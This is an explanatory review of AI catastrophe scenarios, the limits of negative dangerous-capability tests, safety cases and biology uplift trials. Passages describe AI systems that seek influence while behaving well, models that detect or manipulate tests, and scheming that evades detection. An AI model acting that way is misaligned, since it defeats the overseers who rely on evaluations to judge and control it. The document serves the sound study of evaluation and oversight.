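In the slower scenario, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can easily measure. Trial and error can show which message is most likely to make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, an automated police force might reduce reported crimes by suppressing complaints. People would keep improving the measures until the systems became too complicated to understand. They might be getting richer throughout, so they might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

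In his other account, which ends more violently, training may produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. These would be hard to detect because being useful is a good way to gain influence, so they would do well in training and at work. They might behave well until a war or natural disaster left society unable to recover from many of them failing at once. Christiano thinks fast progress would make both outcomes worse, but he would still worry if the change took several years. He adds that if people deal well with small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one to serve as a clear warning.

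Hanson objects that economists already understand this problem. When people hire an agent, such as a lawyer or manager, they can't see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent may take some extra benefit, which economists call an *agency rent*. Hanson points out that most economic models of the problem assume perfectly rational agents, yet predict only modest losses. He suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch is not obviously worse off with cleverer advisers.

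Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano about this in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, and he replied that his account needs only ordinary agency rents. In his account, the main loss comes later, when AI systems use the wealth and influence they have accumulated, and the economic models don't cover that stage. His reply answers the objection that the story contradicts economics, but it provides no evidence that the story is likely, so Hanson's request for evidence is still reasonable.

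A second account attributes the danger to many smaller harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity's prospects, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative picture, manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses gradually weaken institutions and people's trust in them, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. Several of these harms don't require advanced reasoning, so finding that models lack it gives little reassurance about this route to catastrophe.

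The idea is hard to test because Kasirzadeh leaves open how much damage society could absorb before it reached the critical threshold. Without an estimate, the hypothesis is consistent with a society that suffers many AI harms and doesn't collapse, since the threshold could always be a little higher. The account is useful as a warning against treating every harm separately, but it gives no reason to expect a collapse by any particular date. It also implies that a collapse could be abrupt even if every ability behind it had improved smoothly.

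Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers earn wages and spend them, and governments depend on citizens for taxes and labour. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for labour has been about 60% for over a century.

People could lose economic and political influence even if no AI system plans a takeover and no ability appears suddenly. Suppose AI systems can do most jobs better or more cheaply. Companies that keep human workers lose business to those that don't. As wages fall, people have less power as consumers, and a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change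 harder to resist. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the extreme version, people can no longer afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out how people fight back, through the strikes, political movements and conflicts that have redirected earlier technologies. People may also react to what they expect AI to do, long before it does it.

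This is a serious objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but Kulveit's team did consider resistance. They argue that people who hold back will lose out to competitors who don't, and that each weakened institution makes the others harder to defend. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. A strike loses most of its power once employers have replaced their workers, so resistance would have to succeed before people lost most of their economic power.

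Evidence on whether that loss has begun is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, and others that found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. These findings could reflect an early stage of the process Kulveit's team describe, or an ordinary adjustment to a new technology.

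This kind of harm would be hard to prevent by testing models one at a time, because it would come from millions of models working well, and every one of them could pass its safety tests. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to people being unable to meet their basic needs. It places much of the remedy outside the AI systems, in managing how society adopts them and making sure people's needs are met.

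## What a negative test for a dangerous capability can establish

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm. To support this, they give it tasks related to the harm and report that it failed. Such a failure can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on which tasks the testers chose, how many trials they ran and how hard they tried to make the model succeed.

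### How developers build a test

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that companies, which already tested models for bias and false statements, also test for abilities that could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths. They listed nine, including hacking, deception and long-term planning. They also wanted to test whether a model tends to use its abilities for harm, but they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities alone would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody might misuse it or that it might have harmful aims of its own.

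A test of this kind has four parts. The first is a threat model, such as the one in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) in which AI systems earn enough money online to keep copies of themselves running and slowly gain power. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the second part is a harmless *proxy task*, such as opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. The third is a threshold, the level of success that would count as a warning. *Safety Cases* suggests 50% correct for a set of questions about biological weapons. The fourth is *elicitation*, which means getting the model's best performance by using prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computation.

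Companies' safety policies have thresholds too, but these describe real-world abilities. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy says that Anthropic cannot yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Somebody therefore has to argue from a model's test score to a conclusion about what it can do in the real world.

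Testers also have to distinguish a model that can't do something from one that refuses. Most public models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal isn't evidence of inability, because a user may find a way around it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing models both with and without their safeguards. Anthropic, for example, tested whether a version of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could run a simulated covert influence campaign. The tests in Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) instead measure propensity, so a good score shows that a model usually responds well but doesn't show that it is unable to cause the harm.

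### No harmful answers in 300 trials

Suppose testers ask a model 300 times for something dangerous and it never provides it. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If a model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials is about 5%. A higher rate would have produced at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. When no trial produces a harmful answer, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound.

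If people then make a million similar requests, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 harmful answers. The test doesn't rule this out, though it doesn't make it likely, since the true rate may be zero. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a harmful answer.

The 300 trials may also contain less information than they appear to. If the testers asked 30 questions ten times each, and the model always responds to a given question in the same way, the results are equivalent to only 30 trials, and the upper bound is almost 10%.

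Tests of agents usually involve far fewer attempts because each one is expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that 300 attempts at AISI's simulated cyberattack would cost $0.9 million to $1.5 million. If an agent fails all ten of ten attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is 26%.

### The chance that a model has the ability anyway

A developer usually wants to know how likely it is that a model has an ability that the test didn't find. This depends on how likely the ability was beforehand and how often the test catches it when it is present. Suppose the chance beforehand was 30%, and the test never reports an ability that isn't there. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability and 700 would not:

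| | Test that catches the ability 60% of the time | Test that catches it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Negative results from models with the ability | 120 | 15 |
| Negative results from models without it | 700 | 700 |
| Chance that a model with a negative result has the ability | 120 / 820 ≈ 15% | 15 / 715 ≈ 2% |

After either test, the testers would report that they did not find the ability. But the weaker test has only halved the probability that the model has it, while the stronger one has cut that probability by more than nine-tenths.

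The starting probability matters just as much. If a model is nearly as capable as another that can already do the task, the chance that it can do the task too might be 80% before testing. A negative result from the stronger test would then lower that to about 17%. A negative result that was convincing for an early model can therefore be unconvincing for a later one, even if the test works equally well on both.

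A second test helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If two independent tests each catch the ability 60% of the time, negative results on both reduce a 30% probability that the model has it to about 6%. If both tests would miss it for the same reason, such as a poor set of tools, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at about 15%, where the first negative result left it.

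Testers rarely know how often their test would detect an ability in a model that has it. They could estimate this by testing models known to have the ability, but for a new ability there may be no such model.

### A trial too small to detect a doubling

Some tests measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they already had. Suppose a trial compares 50 people who have an AI system with 50 who don't, and the system doubles the true success rate from 5% to 10%. On average, five people would succeed with the system and two or three without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

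The usual test for comparing two proportions would give a statistically significant result at the 5% level only about 15% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which is stricter with small numbers, would do so about 6% of the time. Most such trials would show no significant effect even though the system had doubled the success rate. To detect the doubling 80% of the time, the researchers would need about 435 people in each group.

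Trials like this are more informative when researchers report the range of effects that fits their data. If three people (6%) succeeded in each group, the best estimate would be no uplift. But the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about nine, and a rise from 6% to 15% could matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon.

### How much elicitation can change a result

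Weak elicitation is one of the main reasons a test might miss an ability. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much chain-of-thought prompting improved its performance. A test run in those months would have underestimated what users could later get from the same model.

The size of the gain varies a lot. When METR switched scaffolds, the time horizons it measured changed only modestly, while reinforcement learning more than quadrupled R1-Zero's score on AIME problems. More computation would probably have helped Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attack.

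The number of attempts also matters. Testers who try ten times will usually miss an ability that works 1% of the time, but a criminal who tries 500 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a better than 99% chance of success.

A test meant to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs to give the model as much help as a malicious user could, the opposite of the design of Lu and colleagues' experiment.

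Clymer and colleagues describe a much stronger approach, in which testers do the proxy tasks themselves, fine-tune the model on their solutions and check whether it still fails. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on. Fine-tuning on solutions can also miss a capability, because the testers may have too few solutions or the model may be able to do the task in a different way. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that developers document their elicitation and have independent reviewers examine it, along with transcripts of the model's attempts.

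The amount of elicitation needed depends on the threat. For misuse, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that testers can give themselves advantages that criminals won't have. They can fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished model. If the testers still fail, a criminal will probably fail too. For a model that might act on its own, testers would have to get close to the limit of what it can do, and the paper finds no clear way to show that they have. Anthropic's policy also warns that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

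### Whether the proxy task measures the right thing

In 2023, Google DeepMind was developing a test meant to measure manipulation, in which a model had to lead an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. Whether a model that did badly on this test would also be unable to talk someone into transferring money is a question of *construct validity*, a term from psychology. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains it as whether a measurement accurately reflects what it is intended to measure.

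A test's name is a poor guide to what it measures. When Kearns used a standard method from psychology to look for the abilities behind a large set of benchmark results, the main factor seemed to be mostly a stand-in for model size. Scores can also change when researchers reword a question or change the names in an arithmetic problem, so a low score may have little to do with the intended ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) similarly argues that tests of agents indicate a general direction but that researchers overstate their precision.

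What a result means also depends on how difficult the proxy is compared with the dangerous task:

| Proxy task | If the model fails | If the model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Much easier than the dangerous task, and necessary for it | Good evidence that it can't do the dangerous task | Little evidence that it can |
| Harder than the dangerous task | Little evidence that it can't do the dangerous task | Good evidence that it can |

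Easy tests are useful only until models pass them. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high.

An easy task used as a proxy may also be unnecessary for the harm. A model might fail to open a Mechanical Turk account because the site blocks automated visitors, but still be able to earn money by writing software or committing fraud. Barnett and Thiergart make the general point that failing the proxy is weak evidence of safety if there is another route to the harm that the testers didn't think of.

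### Rare behaviour among millions of requests

The upper bound of 1% applies to an average over all requests, but a few unusual requests may carry nearly all the risk. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests each have a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the rest have none. A test of 300 requests chosen at random has a 97% chance of including none of the risky ones. If all million requests are sent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

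Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from a small test. They estimated the probability *p* that each request would produce a harmful answer, even if the answer they happened to see was harmless. If a model answers *n* requests once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

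A larger sample of requests will usually include some that are riskier than any in the test. To predict how risky, Jones and colleagues convert each test request's probability of producing the dangerous behavior, *p*, to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least that high, then extend the line to rarer requests.

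The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the risk of the most dangerous request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some of the other forecasts were so far off that the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities.

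This improves on counting harmful answers, which would often give the developer a count of zero. But it assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will send. The simulated attackers, unlike real ones, didn't change their approach after a refusal. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword, which is only a rough substitute for measuring useful help.

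Rare answers matter most in tests of safeguards and propensity. A model that gives correct instructions for a weapon once in 100,000 requests already has the knowledge, and a test of ability should have found it by other means.

### When failure is good evidence of inability

Some negative results are very convincing. Suppose a model can't write a short working program, even after fine-tuning on many examples. A model that could carry out a whole cyberattack alone would almost never fail such a test. If the test would catch 99.9% of models with that ability, a negative result reduces a 30% probability that the model has it to about 0.04%.

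Developers can use results like this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Clymer and colleagues compare the possible arguments to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be in jail, or may simply not be a thief. An *inability argument* is like saying that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. It runs roughly as follows:

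1. The testers have identified the ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm.
2. A model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out any of these plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which would have revealed the ability.
4. The model will still fail them after any changes made while it is in use.
5. The testers are about as good at finding ways to cause harm as the people or systems they are worried about.

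Clymer and colleagues also recommend establishing a *margin of safety* by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task to see how far it is from managing the real one. If it fails even the easy versions, a better prompt or scaffold is unlikely to make it succeed at the real task.

Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro about *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both a basic awareness of its situation and the ability to avoid detection as skilfully as the best people to cause severe harm this way. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

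Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they rated the test results as moderate evidence that the model couldn't reliably do the tasks DeepMind had set, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither mistake involved skilful concealment. They are good counterexamples to the idea that ordinary oversight stops everyone except the most skilful saboteurs, though because both were accidents, they don't show that an AI system is likely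 to cause such damage on purpose. The reviewers held the argument to the standard for a decision to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to make such a decision.

Barnett and Thiergart think negative tests should count as evidence of safety only if the developer publishes and justifies the assumptions behind them, and that regulators should halt development if the justification is inadequate. They believe developers may be able to justify the assumptions for misuse, with help from experts on the relevant threats. They doubt that developers can currently do so for a model acting on its own, which might find a way to cause harm that no person had considered.

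This criticism has less force when the margin of safety is large. Even without a complete list of threats, we can be confident that GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, won't take over the world, because it lacks broad skills that almost any plan would require. The criticism is much stronger for current models, which have many of those skills. An argument that they couldn't take over has to rely on more specific weaknesses, and the testers may be wrong about which weaknesses matter.

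### How long a negative result lasts

A negative result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer fine-tunes a model or gives it new tools in a way that could increase risk. If the weights are public, anyone can make such changes, and the developer can't withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous.

The next model may also succeed where the last one failed, as PaLM did on Word in Context. DeepMind's outside reviewers criticised its testing policy for assuming that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the models developed before the next scheduled test will too. DeepMind cited the absence of abilities such as situational awareness as evidence of safety, but it has a commercial reason to improve situational awareness because it makes a model more useful.

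If abilities improve steadily, developers can use the margin of safety and a doubling time, such as the one Kinniment and colleagues reported, to estimate how long a negative test result will remain valid. The estimate will be rough because multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount, as Fithian found.

If abilities can increase suddenly, the margin may disappear with a single new model. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models. Evidence on emergence therefore affects how soon a developer needs to test again, even if its current model fails every dangerous task.

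In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected inability arguments to work only for a while. If capabilities keep growing, models will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds, and developers will have to argue that safeguards prevent harm. Clymer and colleagues similarly think inability arguments can be very strong for weak models, but that any system able to automate half of the economy's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

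When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model would help them, but it no longer had the negative result it had relied on.

Developers still use inability arguments for higher thresholds. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, partly because it had several of the same weaknesses as an earlier model. Anthropic also judged the model far from able to replace the company's own researchers. Outside reviewers don't always find such arguments sufficient. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, but METR's *Review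 of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high.

Inability arguments may soon stop working for hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A developer with such evidence can no longer rely on the model being too weak to do serious harm, and has to show that its safeguards and limits on access will hold.

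## Trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology

Besides testing models on their own, researchers have run trials of whether AI helps people with work related to biological weapons. They gave some people an AI system and others only the internet, then compared how well each group did. Several of these trials found no clear difference, and AI companies have had to decide how much that should reassure them.

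### Two written exercises from January 2024

The research organisation RAND ran one of the first trials as a red-team exercise, in which researchers act as attackers (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Twelve teams of three people each had seven weeks to write an attack plan for one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from summer 2023. Eight specialists in biology or security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

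Plans averaged 3.30 with a model and 3.52 without one. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. The published team scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so the exercise couldn't rule out a modest benefit. Even a gain of 0.8 would still have left the average plan with multiple flaws on RAND's scale.

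One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines, and the result partly reflects the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge. The mix of people in a team seemed to matter more than access to a model. Two extra teams that had a model but little knowledge of biology produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans. An extra team of people skilled at getting round safeguards produced the best plan, but judging by their chat logs, they scored well mainly because they read published papers carefully.

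Mouton and colleagues at RAND concluded that the models could not usefully help someone plan a biological attack. They added that they had not measured how far short the models fell and had tested only planning, not laboratory work. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that RAND's broader conclusion that language models don't increase the risk of an attack may overstate the results, which concern only plans.

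In the same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written research tasks, and graders marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used GPT-4.

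GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups gave up to 50 comparisons, and a full correction for 50 would count a result as significant only if chance would produce it less than once in a thousand times. OpenAI notes that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and so made no correction.

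Such corrections guard against false alarms, but OpenAI notes that missing a real danger could do much more harm. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and might help experts find information. It also warned that the study could detect only very large effects, that GPT-4 had no web access, and that nobody knew how much uplift would be dangerous. Making something dangerous also takes much more than finding information.

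Neither RAND nor OpenAI found a statistically significant effect. RAND took its result as evidence that the models didn't help, while OpenAI took its own as a possible early sign that they did. OpenAI's reading seems more careful for its own data, since its estimates were positive and its test was weak.

### Expert questions and novice answers

By 2025, developers had harder question sets. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built to measure practical help with virology experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. In its hardest format, each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes all the true statements and no false ones.

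Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in this format, which requires judging all five statements correctly. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently, would also score about 22% (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), so the low average doesn't mean the experts knew little.

OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on this test, even on questions within the experts' own specialities. Anthropic decided in May 2025 that the test could no longer help rule out danger, because an earlier Claude model had scored above the expert average. The scores show that models can answer difficult practical questions, but they don't measure whether a beginner would know what to ask or could act on the answer.

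Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could at least use models to answer such questions. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, sometimps with several leading models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program but were new to biology, did longer tasks on a computer, with a limit of 13 hours for the longest.

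On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, slightly above the experts' 22.2%. Across all the tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), in the two groups.

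A critical review, *Novice Uplift?*, objects that 17% is still low and that nobody entered a laboratory. Experts also scored low under such strict marking, so the low percentage is less reassuring than it looks. A more serious weakness is that the results on written questions come from only ten people. But the uplift was large and appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

The exception was a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Scores were 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of AI's benefit on other tasks came from finding the right information, which the paper had already supplied in this one. The comparison is less reliable because some models refused to help with this task and the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section.

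### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Developers have also run uplift trials before releasing models. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
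|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out danger. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of 2.86 times.

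The multiple also depends on how well people do without AI. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, and this trial could not have reached the fivefold mark. Every participant also made at least one critical error, so a score of 63% did not represent a workable plan.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site and its partners, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model producing a virus. They had a safety course and an equipped laboratory, but no written procedures.

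The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered in advance that their main measure would be completion of all three core tasks.

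| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The 95% confidence interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

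The secondary results mostly favour AI, though weakly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The cell-culture result was significant among people who attended regularly, and the AI group completed that task about six days sooner. This was one of many comparisons, so it needs confirmation. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

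After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect was positive. This analysis is more sensitive than the main comparison but less reliable, because the researchers had not planned it before the trial.

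Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that a large effect is unlikely but that there are signs of a modest one, which is a fair summary. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both success rates and the gap between them.

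### Why strong answers and weak results can both be right

A written question is usually clear and complete because an expert wrote it. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the reply makes sense. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never sent a model a photograph, although many laboratory problems are visible. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques.

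Time also matters, because a person with only the internet may fail a test question when the answer takes hours to find, but may still find it over eight weeks. AI would then save time without greatly changing who succeeds. The faster progress on cell culture fits this explanation, as does the long virology task on which AI gave no benefit once everyone had the right paper.

Even a large gain in knowledge can be hard to detect when the practical work is difficult. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a correct plan from 20% to 60%, and one in ten of those with a correct plan can carry it out. Overall success rises from 2% to 6%. With 77 people in each group, an average of one or two would succeed without AI and four or five with it, a difference the trial would usually miss.

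But lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks. The researchers looked at one task, choosing the right materials, which participants could do at a computer before starting the practical work.

Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, a success rate of 21%, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. However, the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Among these people with a workable plan, the success rate was 41% (12 of 29). The models had often given wrong advice.

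The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with better advice, since people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. This makes the 2025 result weaker evidence about current models, but the reanalysis doesn't show how much current models would help, because it compared their advice without testing new participants in a laboratory.

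### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards before the laboratory trial produced results. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the company's first model released under a stricter standard. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 reached the threshold of giving people with basic technical training significant help with biological or similar weapons. But its policy required the stricter standard for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

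The evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one automated virology task, just above the level Anthropic counted as a sign of danger, and 0.72 on another, in the uncertain range. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the warning level of 27. Outside specialists thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages, but found that it made errors that would stop many people from succeeding.

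Under the new standard, separate AI classifiers check users' requests and the model's responses, and block a narrow range of material about weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI expected to face the same decision. In June 2025, its head of safety systems said that some successors to o3 would probably reach the company's "High" level for biology (Fortune, 2025). That level means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July, OpenAI applied the level for the first time, to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks.

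OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent met this definition. The agent failed the same hard virology questions as o3, but it answered four of ten questions that required a thorough search of the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven specialists who tried it thought it would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience. They expected novices to need practical skill and judgement in addition to its help, and some of its mistakes could have delayed a user by months.

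OpenAI acted because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each improvement looked minor, but together they might have put the model over it. A developer watching only for a sudden jump would have had no obvious moment to act.

### Whether to act before there is proof

The main argument for acting is that a missing safeguard could contribute to a pandemic, which would be far worse than inconveniencing some biologists with an unnecessary one. In a public statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that releasing ChatGPT agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't be sure it was dangerous.

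Getting proof also takes a long time, much longer than the gap between new models. METR (2026) reports that the laboratory trial occupied four people for over a year. Its results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session.

Some specialists think the danger is clearer than the trials suggest. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a later RAND publication, reaches the opposite conclusion to RAND's 2024 exercise. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on novices' lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard, since some misuse would require only basic skills. The finding that 55% of novices managed cell culture without AI gives this argument some support.

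A company can almost never rule out a small uplift, so a rule that requires safeguards until it does could apply to every capable model indefinitely. Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times avoids this by setting an acceptable level of uplift. The laboratory trial, whose participants could use Opus 4, had an upper limit of 2.62 times. Taken at face value, that would put the models of mid-2025 just within the acceptable range.

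That comparison supports only limited conclusions, because the participants were not expert users of AI and the trial left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Still, if later trials with better models and more practised users found the same, the result should count in favour of relaxing a precaution.

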